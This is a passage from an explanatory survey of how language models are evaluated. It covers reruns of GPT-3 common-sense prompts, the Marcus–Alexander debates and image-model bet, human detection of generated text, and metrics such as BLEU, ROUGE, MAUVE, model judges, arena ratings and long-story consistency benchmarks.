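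| Model and setting | Right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, temperature 0 | 25 of 39 | 64% |
| Original GPT-3, temperature 0.7 | 7 of 38 | 18% |
| text-davinci-002, temperature 0.7 | 17 of 39 | 44% |

At the same temperature, the newer model did much better than the original, passing 11 prompts that the original failed and failing one that the original passed. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 160 comparisons. Compared with the original model at temperature 0, the newer model gained four prompts and lost 12, a split that would occur by chance about once in 13 comparisons. Pooling the two settings averaged a large improvement with an apparent decline, which produced the "slight" change that Davis and Marcus reported.

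Neither comparison is perfect. The 2020 runs at temperature 0.7 also used the penalty on repeated words, and the 2022 grading marked answers down for repeating the prompt. But the comparison at similar temperatures is surely the fairer one, and it supports Alexander's view that the model had improved.

The 2022 model also failed some prompts that the original GPT-3 had answered correctly. In one prompt, a person's mother was in Barcelona at the time of the birth, while the father was in Tokyo. At temperature 0, the original model placed the birth in Barcelona, while the 2022 model placed it in an airplane. Another prompt tells a walker that anyone who reaches the town of Gloucester has gone past the bridge. The original model told the walker to turn back at both temperature settings, while the newer one recommended continuing north. As Davis and Marcus pointed out, developers release a model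 if it is better on average, and nobody checks that it still solves every problem its predecessor solved.

### Why retesting only failures misleads

Davis and Marcus also objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Retesting only failures can make a model seem much better even when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly. If a tester runs 100 prompts, about 50 will fail. If the tester reruns those 50 on the same model, about 25 will succeed. Rerunning the 50 successes too would produce about 25 new failures, leaving the total about the same.

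In practice, prompts differ in difficulty. If prompt i succeeds with probability pᵢ each time, the expected share of old failures that come out right on a second run is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

When every pᵢ is 0.5, half of the failures would disappear on a rerun, as in the example. If half the prompts succeed 90 per cent of the time and the rest 10 per cent, the overall success rate is still 50 per cent, but only 18 per cent of the failures would disappear. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, none would. Knowing how many failures would disappear by chance requires running the old model more than once on each prompt, and hardly anyone did this.

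The 2020 tests come closest to providing such data. GPT-3 failed 37 of the first 135 tests at temperature 0.7. At temperature 0, the same model succeeded on 17 of those 37 prompts (46 per cent).

Two of Alexander's four clear successes on the six GPT-3 failures were the dining table and the cigarette, which the original model had already got right at its other setting. This weakens his result. Even if each prompt had only an even chance of success, the probability of getting at least four out of six right would be 34 per cent.

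His result for the GPT-2 prompts is harder to dismiss. GPT-2 scored 20.6 per cent on Marcus's pilot benchmark, and a model with that accuracy would have only about a 2 per cent chance of getting five or more of the nine prompts right. This is a rough guide because the benchmark used different questions, but Marcus himself accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

Chance cannot plausibly explain GPT-4's perfect score. A model that got each prompt right half the time would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts. Even a model that was right 80 per cent of the time would do so in only 3.5 per cent of attempts. The user first asked GPT-4 for short completions, which Marcus and Davis had not done with GPT-3, but this probably does not explain most of the difference in scores.

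### Had the newer models seen the answers?

A newer model can also do better on an old prompt because the prompt, or a discussion of it, was in its training data. In *How Not to Test GPT-3* (2023), a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, Marcus and Davis wrote that what they publish often ends up in training data, so success on their old examples means little. They advised testers to avoid well-known puzzles and asked companies to let users mark test questions as off limits for training.

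The objection is reasonable, but a model trained on the published prompts wouldn't necessarily learn the right answers. The 2020 list paired the prompts with GPT-3's continuations, many of which were wrong, so a model trained on it could learn that someone who drinks cranberry and grape juice dies. The magazine article, however, added comments that gave some of the correct answers, including taking the legs off the table, which the newer GPT-3 proposed to Alexander.

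Rewording a prompt helps test whether a model has memorised the answer. Alexander wrote that he tried a similar example alongside each of the nine GPT-2 prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had inserted answers by hand. Another LessWrong user changed a couple of the prompts slightly, and GPT-4 did just as well. These checks are evidence against simple memorisation of the wording, but they were small, and nobody published a full set of reworded prompts with the results.

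Marcus and Davis reported the opposite with GPT-3, where a slightly different question often brought the same failure back. In 2022, many people were excited about adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, which raised scores on some benchmarks. Davis tried it on a question about when a cow that died yesterday will be alive again. GPT-3 answered that the burial would take a few hours and the birth of a new cow would take nine months. He and Marcus had already used this example elsewhere, and GPT-3 still got it wrong.

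### What the two sides disagreed about

Alexander mainly argued that there was a pattern in which critics find a task that a model fails and say it requires real intelligence, a larger model solves it a year or two later, and the critics find a harder task. He claimed that none of the published failures had revealed something that larger models would always lack, but he did not claim that this proved Marcus wrong.

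Replying in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus accepted that newer systems were more likely to get any given example right, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he argued that the general kinds of failure were what mattered, such as errors in physical, biological or social reasoning, and that these remained because the systems still had no model of the world. He added that he and Davis had been limited to about 150 tests of GPT-3, run as a favour, so no single example was likely to be perfectly solid.

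He offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in another post on Astral Codex Ten, because he expected the same thing. He and Alexander disagreed about whether those failures would be evidence of a limit.

Alexander thought such failures would not persist as models grew. GPT-3, roughly a hundred times the size of GPT-2, reasoned noticeably better, and he saw no reason for the improvement to stop just below the human level. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. A child can give silly answers without lacking any part of the brain that adults have, so silly answers alone cannot show that a model lacks some essential mechanism. But one child is a very small sample, and the comparison doesn't show that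 the child and the model fail for the same reasons.

Alexander was unsure of his own theory. He put the odds that scaling alone would lead to a model of the world at close to 50-50. He gave a 66 per cent chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

The psychologist Steven Pinker sided with Marcus in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. He argued that even if it did, this would not show that human language works the way GPT does, or that the models were approaching general intelligence.

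The reruns fit Alexander's account of individual failures better than Pinker's doubts. They also undermine the inference Marcus drew in 2020, because several failures he had offered as evidence against a whole approach disappeared in later models built in much the same way. His later position, that the kinds of problem remain, is harder to assess because even rare failures would support it. "Physical reasoning" covers an enormous range of questions, and a model that fails one in a thousand still fails some. A fair test would fix the kind of question in advance, draw new examples at random, and record how often each model fails. Marcus came close to this measure when he conceded that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt.

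### The bet on image models

Alexander did make a bet in June 2022, with a reader called Vitor, and it concerned pictures. Image models of the time could draw all the things in a prompt but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, they might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor doubted that better pattern-matching would solve this. Alexander bet 100 dollars that by June 2025 a model would get at least three of five such prompts right in every detail, with ten attempts at each. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), he published the history:

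| Date | Model | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available model | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Staff of the data company Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Staff of Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern Branwen, the agreed referee |

Alexander had declared victory in September 2022, when he counted three successes, but Surge's graders accepted only one. They rejected the llama, for example, because the bell on its tail looked more like a globe.

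In a comment under a post by Marcus, Vitor admitted that allowing the best of ten images made the task too easy. Even a model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have about a 77 per cent chance of winning the bet. But GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered combining parts into a whole. He wrote that the five prompts had been public for three years and that developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed in all four attempts.

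Marcus also reported a success that counts against his own explanation. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. This prompt resembles those in the bet but was not one of them, so GPT-4o could hardly have memorised it. More likely, it had learned to handle moderately complex scenes but still failed when there were many unusual details at once. Alexander similarly found that GPT-4o made mistakes when asked to draw a fox wearing lipstick, holding a ball, reading a newspaper with a given headline and carrying a raven with a key.

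Alexander suspected the model was running into something like the limits of human working memory, and expected planning and checking to fix the problem. In *Open Thread 390*, he said his post had already answered Marcus's objections. The post had dealt with the harder prompts but did not discuss whether the five public ones were in the training data. Marcus offered a new bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

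### Newer models, newer prompts

Few people seem to have rerun the 2020 text prompts since GPT-4. Davis's own list, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, has entries up to July 2025, including a rerun of tests on image models, but no rerun of those text prompts after June 2022.

In *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later* (2025), Marcus and Davis wrote that more recent models no longer made the same specific mistakes as GPT-3 but still lacked a robust understanding of the world. Davis had found that a preview model from OpenAI treated an astronaut on the far side of the Moon as able to see the Earth and confused the upswing of a pendulum with its downswing. The Moon example is good evidence for their claim that a kind of failure can persist after models stop failing on particular examples, because the 2020 collection contained four prompts about what an astronaut on the Moon would see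 during an eclipse, two of them set on the far side. The original GPT-3 had failed all four at both settings.

Marcus made a similar complaint in August 2025, in *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. He pointed to GPT-5's trouble following the rules of chess and to continuing errors with parts and wholes in images. These are much harder tests than counting trophies, so GPT-5 could fail them and still be a far better reasoner than GPT-2.

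*Same Questions. New Models. Mixed Results* (2026) tested several generations of OpenAI models on a small set of new questions that look trivial. Performance had improved overall, but a newer model was not always better than an older one, which Davis and Marcus had also found with the frogs.

In a popular 2026 prompt, the user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (2026), the blogger chorrocks scored 51 runs in May, each in a fresh chat. There were 11 clear passes, 21 failures and 19 results in between, of which 10 were close to a pass and nine were classed as verbose. So some models released years after GPT-4 could still miss a fact that is obvious to most people.

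Four of the 21 failures came from versions of GPT-5, from 5.2 to 5.5, that recommended walking in exactly the same words with their reasoning mode off. As chorrocks pointed out, these were not four independent failures of reasoning. They also don't show what the same models would do with reasoning mode on.

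## How is the quality of generated text judged?

Stories are harder to grade than questions with one right answer, because two good continuations of the same opening may not have a sentence in common. To compare how well models write, researchers have used human readers, formulas and, increasingly, other language models as judges.

### Can readers tell who wrote a text?

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it asked people to guess whether a person or a model had written short news articles. Its researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news website and had models of several sizes write articles of about 200 words for them. About 80 people in the United States judged each model's articles, mixed with real ones. A program chose the articles, so nobody could pick out the best.

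Participants who tried to tell GPT-3's news articles from human-written ones were right 76 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 52 per cent for the largest, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They were right about 86 per cent of the time for a deliberately bad model, which the researchers included to check that participants were paying attention. In a second test, with articles of about 500 words, participants were also right 52 per cent of the time for the largest model.

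The article that fooled the most people reported a split in the United Methodist Church. Only 12 per cent of guesses about whether a human wrote it were right, even though the article contradicts itself. It first describes a plan for a new, conservative denomination, then attributes the plan to people who opposed stricter rules on gay clergy and same-sex weddings. Readers either missed the contradiction or thought a journalist could have written it. An incoherent article could pass the test because it measured whether readers took an article for human work.

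Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, ran a larger test with stories, news articles and recipes. They paid 780 online workers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five texts. Workers who read human and GPT-2 texts were right 57.9 per cent of the time, and those who read human and GPT-3 texts, 49.9 per cent. The biggest drop was for stories, from 62 to 48 per cent.

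In a sample of 150 responses about GPT-3, the workers explained their guesses by commenting on form, such as spelling and tone, nearly twice as often as on meaning. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, and others as a sign of a machine. Workers marked about half of their guesses "definitely" for each model, so they were just as confident when guessing at random. Clark and colleagues tried three short kinds of training, and the best raised accuracy to only about 55 per cent.

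### A finding about readers

A model's text can seem better than it is if people read it carelessly. In *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023), students played a game in which a ten-sentence passage starts as human writing and usually switches to a model's text partway through. Players saw one sentence at a time and had to spot the switch. They found the exact sentence 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

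In some rounds, the passage switched to an unrelated news article. Players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5 in these rounds, not far above the overall average of 2.08, although the researchers had expected the switch to be trivial to spot. Players who received a detailed guide, and course credit for scoring well, improved with practice, while those who got credit just for taking part did not.

The clearest evidence that judgments of generated text depend on the reader's experience came in January 2025, from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers first asked five people to pick out the generated articles from a set of 60, half of them written by GPT-4o. Those who seldom or never used language models for writing did about as well as chance, but one person who edited models' text every day was nearly perfect. The researchers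 then recruited four more people with similar experience to that person, and they did nearly as well.

| Readers of the same 60 articles | Machine articles they caught | Human articles they wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four with little experience of models' writing | 57% | about 52% |
| Five frequent users | 93% | about 4% |

The articles were the same, so the difference in results came from the readers. Researchers had found that people could not tell generated text from human writing, but the people they had asked were mostly online workers paid a small sum for a quick task.

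The five frequent users then judged articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, including some the researchers had altered to avoid detection. Their majority verdict was wrong about one article in 300. They looked for words that chat models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings.

These results do not show that GPT-4o writes less like a person than GPT-3 did. GPT-3 was a base model that imitated whatever its prompt contained, whereas chat models' writing has recurring patterns that regular users learn to recognise. The five readers were not tested on the GPT-3 articles, and might have done much worse without those patterns to look for. Their accuracy also varied. One reader caught only 80 per cent of the articles by Claude, a model this reader had never used. Another missed all 30 of the o1-pro articles that had been altered to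 sound human.

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) found high accuracy in other languages too. Nineteen people who worked with language models judged nearly 9,000 examples in nine languages and told human from machine text with an average accuracy of 87.6 per cent. Most of these tests were fairly easy, because the judges saw two texts and knew that exactly one was human. When they judged single Arabic tweets instead, their accuracy was 50.1 per cent.

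### Why passing for human is not the same as being good

Wang and colleagues also asked their judges which text they preferred. Preferences were evenly split between human and machine writing, but judges who could not tell which was which tended to prefer the machine's. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes a study of poetry with a similar result. Readers identified the author correctly only 46.6 per cent of the time and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

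Readers can recognise a text as machine-generated and still like it. Bad writing can also make a generated text seem human, because people often write badly. Clark and colleagues took their human-written stories from a Reddit forum without checking their quality.

Ratings also depend on who people think made the work. Dibia describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty and meaning when they were labelled "AI-generated". In Dibia's own analysis of 863 critical Amazon reviews, some reviewers used "AI-generated" simply to mean generic or shallow. A fair test of quality therefore has to hide who or what wrote the text and ask about quality directly.

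### Marking errors one at a time

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) replaced the single verdict with a list of faults. In its system, Scarecrow, a worker reads one paragraph, highlights the smallest stretch of text that contains a problem, and assigns the problem to one of ten types. The worker also rates its severity and explains it. Workers first received $40 to take a training course and had to score at least 90 out of 100 on its test.

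About ten workers read each of 1,300 paragraphs and marked more than 41,000 problems in total. The paragraphs came from people, two sizes of GPT-2, a model of GPT-2's size trained on news, and GPT-3. The main measure was the share of each text that the workers marked.

| Type of problem | Result |
|---|---|
| False facts, offences against common sense, incoherence | Fell as models grew |
| Leaving the subject, bad arithmetic, bad grammar | Stopped falling before GPT-3 |
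| Self-contradiction, redundancy | Rose in some larger models; lower in human text |
| Jargon, claims the reader would need to look up | Most common in human text |

Dou and colleagues had a good explanation for the rise in self-contradiction. The smallest GPT-2 was so often incoherent that it rarely made a claim clear enough to contradict. Self-contradiction can therefore rise as models improve, and a count of contradictions alone would have favoured the model that wrote worst.

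Generation settings affected the number of errors about as much as model size did. When GPT-3 always chose the most likely token, workers marked more errors in its text than in text from the full-sized GPT-2. The researchers then added a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time the model uses it. GPT-3 still chose the top-scoring token, but its text now had as few marked errors as human text.

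In Scarecrow, workers also marked errors in paragraphs written by humans, so some marks reflect a reader's confusion or fussiness. The human score gives a baseline for such marks. The method is slow and expensive, at $3.50 each time a worker reads a paragraph. The paragraphs also had at most 145 tokens, so Scarecrow provides little evidence about whether a long story stays coherent.

### Scores that count shared words

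Scoring text with a formula costs much less than paying people to read it. The oldest formulas in common use compare a model's text with a reference text that a person wrote for the same task. BLEU, which came from machine translation, calculates the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, and the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the fourth root of the product of these four shares, and lowers the score if the model's text is shorter than the reference.

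Suppose the reference is "The doctor said that the patient would recover" and the model writes "The doctor said that the patient would die". Seven of the eight words match, along with six of the seven pairs, five of the six triples and four of the five sequences of four:

BLEU = (7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5)^(1/4) = (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.84

On a scale from 0 to 1, this is a high score for a sentence that means the opposite of the reference. "She is going to get better" has the right meaning but would score 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

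ROUGE, which was designed for summaries, works in a similar way. *ROUGE* (2004) describes several versions that count the words, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with summaries written by people. The simplest version measures the share of the reference's words that the model reproduced, which would be 7/8 for the sentence about the dying patient.

Word overlap makes some sense as a measure of quality in translation, where good answers resemble one another, but it works badly when there are many different good answers. Researchers usually measure a score's agreement with human ratings by correlation, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. In *UNION* (2020), a study of ways to score stories, the word-overlap score BLEU had a correlation with human ratings of between 0.02 and 0.12.

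Results were no better for conversation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) reports very weak correlation, if any, between BLEU and human ratings of replies. Only four replies scored above one billionth, because BLEU multiplies several terms together, and one of them is zero when a reply shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

ROUGE does somewhat better. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) found a correlation of 0.31 between ROUGE scores and human ratings of individual texts. ROUGE correctly gave low scores to bad texts, but it was biased against good ones, which often got low scores too. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) found a moderate correlation for summaries made of sentences copied from the original and only a weak one for summaries in new words, as expected, since ROUGE rewards reuse of the same words.

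### Repetition and diversity

Other formulas need no reference text. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. One model wrote "I was always so excited. I was always so scared." These ten words include six different ones, so distinct-1 is 0.6. Longer texts reuse more words, so the score is only useful for comparing texts of the same length. Self-BLEU applies BLEU to each of a model's outputs, using its other outputs as references. A high score means the outputs resemble one another.

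These scores helped show why so much early output was repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues used each of several methods to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| How the text was produced | Stuck in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Always the likeliest token | 73.66% | 1.5 |
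| Beam search | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Top-k with k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Nucleus sampling, total 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.7 |

Human writing kept moving to less likely words, and Holtzman and colleagues suggested that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. The researchers doubted that larger models trained in the same way would stop producing repetitive text.

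The table also shows the weakness of a repetition score. Sampling from all tokens came very close to the human rate of repetition, even though it produced gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues wrote that such statistics cannot properly measure coherence, so they added human ratings.

In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (September 2019), See, Pappu and colleagues applied a wide range of such measures to the smallest GPT-2. They trained it further on stories from Reddit and compared it with the Fusion Model, a system built to write stories. Each model wrote 1,000 stories of 150 words at each of several values of k.

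The value of k, the number of most likely words a model can choose from at each step, affected repetition far more than the choice of model did. With k = 10, the Fusion Model's distinct-1 (the number of different words as a share of all words) was 42.4 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent for human stories. GPT-2 was almost as repetitive, although it had trained on 45 times as much text. When the models could choose from their whole vocabulary, both came close to the human level.

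See and colleagues also tested whether the models recognised a sensible order of events. They took the first 15 sentences of each human story and made 14 altered versions, each with one pair of neighbouring sentences swapped. GPT-2 gave the original a higher probability than all 14 altered versions in about 98 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. To test how well the models used their prompts, the researchers paired each story with ten possible prompts, including the right one. GPT-2 rated the story most probable with the right prompt 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the Fusion Model.

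See and colleagues read stories generated with a large k in top-k sampling and found that they lacked common sense and did not hold together across sentences. GPT-2 could assign a higher probability to a well-ordered story written by a person without being able to write one. The study had no human raters, so it could not measure the gap between these two abilities.

In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued that training, rather than the method of choosing tokens, was the main cause of repetition. They said it taught models to give repeated sequences and common words too much probability, so they changed the training to also lower the probability of unwanted repeats. The resulting models were less repetitive even when they chose the most likely text, and human raters preferred the models' beam-search output to text from nucleus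 sampling.

The two explanations are compatible. A model's samples can contain the right amount of repetition on average while its single most likely text is still a loop. Changing either how tokens are chosen or how the model is trained can prevent the loop.

### MAUVE

A model can also fail by writing good text of only one kind. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares a collection of a model's texts with a collection of human ones. Its score is affected both by text that people would not write and by kinds of human text that the model leaves out.

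The program first uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then sorts the texts into a set number of groups (500 by default) and calculates the share of the human texts and the share of the model's texts in each group.

Suppose there are only two groups, sport and cooking. Human texts are split evenly, so P = (0.5, 0.5), but nine in ten of the model's texts are about sport, so Q = (0.9, 0.1). The program mixes the two distributions to get R and measures how far each is from the mixture, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

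KL(Q|R) = Σ Q(j) × ln(Q(j)/R(j))

With an equal mixture, R = (0.7, 0.3). The divergence from R is 0.116 for the model's texts and 0.087 for the human texts. The program multiplies each by −5 and takes the exponential, which gives 0.56 and 0.65, the coordinates of one point. A perfect match would put the point at (1, 1). Changing the proportions of the mixture traces out a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it, about 0.67 in this example. Without the mixture, a model that never wrote about cooking would cause a division by zero.

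On web text from the full-sized GPT-2, MAUVE was 0.02 when the model always chose the likeliest token, 0.88 for sampling from all tokens and 0.94 for nucleus sampling. To compare such scores with human opinion, Pillutla and colleagues paid 214 people to choose between pairs of short continuations. The texts came from eight combinations of model size and sampling method, plus human authors. The correlations with how human-like people found the text were as follows:

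| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.95 |
| Perplexity of the generated text | 0.81 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.74 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.60 |
| Repetition | −0.17 |

MAUVE's rank correlation of 0.952 with human raters is impressive, but it rests on only eight items. If there were no ties, this value means that MAUVE and the raters ordered the items identically except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. The correlation was lower, at 0.86, when raters judged how sensible the text was.

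These figures are also not comparable with BLEU's 0.02 to 0.12, which were measured on individual stories. If a score is wrong by a random amount on each text, averaging over 5,000 texts makes the error about 70 times smaller. A formula can therefore rank models well and still be useless for judging a single story. Averaging does not reduce a consistent bias, such as ROUGE's tendency to give copied sentences higher scores.

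*OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested a range of formulas on individual stories. The scores from every formula had a correlation below 0.5 with human ratings. The researchers then damaged human stories in controlled ways, for example by reversing a cause and its effect or changing "agreed" to "disagreed". Most formulas detected repeated sentences and unrelated words, but missed contradictions and events in the wrong order.

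Guan and colleagues also had to filter the human ratings. Each worker rated seven versions of a story, including one written by a human and one deliberately damaged. The researchers discarded that worker's whole set of ratings if the human version scored below 4 out of 5 or the damaged version scored above 2. For stories of about 250 words, they discarded three quarters of the sets.

Another drawback of MAUVE for newer models is that it measures resemblance to human text, so a model that wrote more clearly than the average web page would get a lower score for it.

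### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge can assess a text's meaning, which word counts cannot do, and it costs far less than a trained reader. The tester either gives the judge a prompt and two answers and asks which is better, or gives it one answer to assess against a list of criteria. These judges have well-known biases toward longer answers, answers in a particular position, and text in their own style.

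Position bias is the easiest to check. The tester runs each comparison twice with the answers in opposite orders, and counts a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. To control for length, the tester can compare answers of similar length or correct for the difference statistically. A judge model's preference for its own style is harder to remove. Using a judge from another company helps, but models trained on similar text may favor similar styles.

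Agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is right, because both could make the same mistake. Dibia had GPT-5.2 score reviews for signs that the reviewer suspected a machine author, then had a Grok model independently score a sample of them. The two models' agreement was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is useful evidence that they applied similar criteria, but it doesn't establish that their scores were correct.

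A better check uses cases where the tester knows the right answer. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o read the same articles as their expert readers and judge which were AI-generated. It identified all 30 unaltered GPT-4o articles, but only two of the 30 o1-pro articles altered to sound human. When given a guide based on the experts' explanations, it identified only one of those 30, while the experts' majority verdict was right on all of them. GPT-4o had the experts' criteria but could not apply them as the experts did. This was a test of detecting authorship, and a judge could be better or worse at assessing quality, which seldom has a known answer to check against.

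### Arena ratings

Public arenas such as Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, collect the opinions of ordinary users. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Not every model meets every other equally often, so the arena needs a way to combine the votes into one ranking. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Pillutla and colleagues also used for their human ratings. It gives each model i a score wᵢ such that

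P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵢ − wⱼ)))

A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 75 per cent of votes (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C in 60 per cent (1.5 to 1). The model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C in 82 per cent of votes (4.5 to 1), even if A and C have never been compared. Arenas usually rescale the scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points then means winning 64 per cent of votes.

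The formula assumes that a single number describes how good a model is. If programmers prefer model A and novelists prefer model B, the ranking will depend on how many of each vote. Most voters are also untrained readers, and the workers in Clark and colleagues' study paid more attention to form than to meaning. An answer with a confident tone and neat headings may well beat a plainer, more accurate one.

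Developers can distort the ranking even if no voter cheats. Suppose a company privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, and chance shifts each score by about 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. If the company publishes only that score, it makes the same kind of selection as OpenAI did with the unicorn story. The extra 15 points represent a gain of only about two percentage points in the share of votes, but that can change the order when the leading models are close together. A company can also enter a version that the public cannot use. In April 2025, Meta's entry in Chatbot Arena was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, that differed from the one it released.

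BLEU and MAUVE are rarely used to compare the leading models of 2026. Testers use benchmarks for questions with an answer key, and rely mainly on arena votes and model judges for open-ended writing. Votes and model judges work best on answers short enough to compare side by side. A voter is unlikely to check whether a date is correct, and may not read far enough to notice that a character who died in chapter two is alive in chapter nine.

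## How is consistency tested over a long text?

To catch every contradiction in a long story, a reader has to compare each statement with everything before it. Early tests of whether models could use a wider context did not require this, because the models only had to read a short passage and supply or choose its ending.

### Guessing the last word

LAMBADA is a set of 10,022 passages from unpublished novels whose last word people can guess only from the wider context. In one passage, musicians play a lively jig, people dance all over a courtyard, and the narrator's feet begin to tap. The last sentence is "Aside from writing, I've always loved", and the missing word is "dancing".

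To find such passages, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, first discarded those whose last word a simple language model could predict. They then kept a passage only if two people, one after the other, guessed the exact word after reading the whole passage, and ten others who saw only the last sentence all failed to guess it in three tries each. About one in 25 of the passages that people saw passed every stage.

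None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tested got more than 0.1 per cent right, while picking a random capitalised word from the passage got 7.3 per cent. The models' scores were low partly because the filter had removed passages that similar models found easy. Three years later, GPT-2 scored 63.24 per cent. OpenAI put the human score at over 95 per cent, which is also partly due to the filter, because it kept only passages whose missing word two people had already guessed.

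LAMBADA tests whether a model can use a clue in a passage of about 75 tokens to supply a missing word. In more than 80 per cent of passages, that word appears earlier in the text. Because a novelist wrote each passage and kept it consistent, and the model adds only one word, a model could get every item right and still get the main character's name wrong two pages into its own story.

In the Story Cloze test, a model reads the first four sentences of an everyday story and chooses which of two endings makes sense. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models* (2020) describes the stories as following one main character through a series of events linked by cause or time. The model only has to recognise a coherent text, as GPT-2 did in See and colleagues' test with swapped sentences.

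### Two thousand long stories

ConStory-Bench, a benchmark from March 2026, tests whether the long stories that models write are consistent. To build it, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Lost in Stories*) took stories from seven public collections and had a language model turn each one into a prompt for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of the 2,000 prompts, 751 give only a situation. The others supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

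Li and colleagues defined 19 types of error in five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the story's world, factual details, and narrative style. Examples of these errors include a journey that takes two different lengths of time, a character who forgets an old friend, and a city whose location changes.

The checker is also a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. It reads each story with a separate prompt for each category and extracts passages that might conflict with others. It then compares them in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages, gives their positions and explains the conflict, so a person can check the verdict. In one story, for example, a character named Dorian has blue eyes in the sixth paragraph and emerald eyes in the seventeenth.

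Longer stories have more room for errors, so the main score is a density:

errors per 10,000 words = number of errors / (number of words / 10,000)

Li and colleagues calculate this for each story and average the results for each model. Some of their scores are as follows:

| Model | Average length (words) | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning mode | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
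| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 |
| LongWriter-Zero, trained for long texts | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both average 0.09 errors per story, or about one error in every 11 stories. But GPT-5's stories are more than seven times as long, so its density is about a sixth of GPT-4o's. (Dividing 0.09 by the average lengths gives 0.73 and 0.10. The published densities differ slightly because they average the densities of individual stories.)

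Even this comparison may unfairly favor GPT-4o. A contradiction needs two statements, so a story 7.3 times as long has about 53 times as many pairs that could conflict. GPT-4o also did not write to the requested length. None of its stories reached 3,000 words, so these results don't show how consistent it would have been over 9,000.

Li and colleagues also rank the models' stories for each prompt by the number of words divided by one plus the number of errors. This stops a model from winning by writing very little, but it rewards length too much. A 9,000-word story with three contradictions scores 2,250, while a 1,241-word story with no errors scores 1,241.

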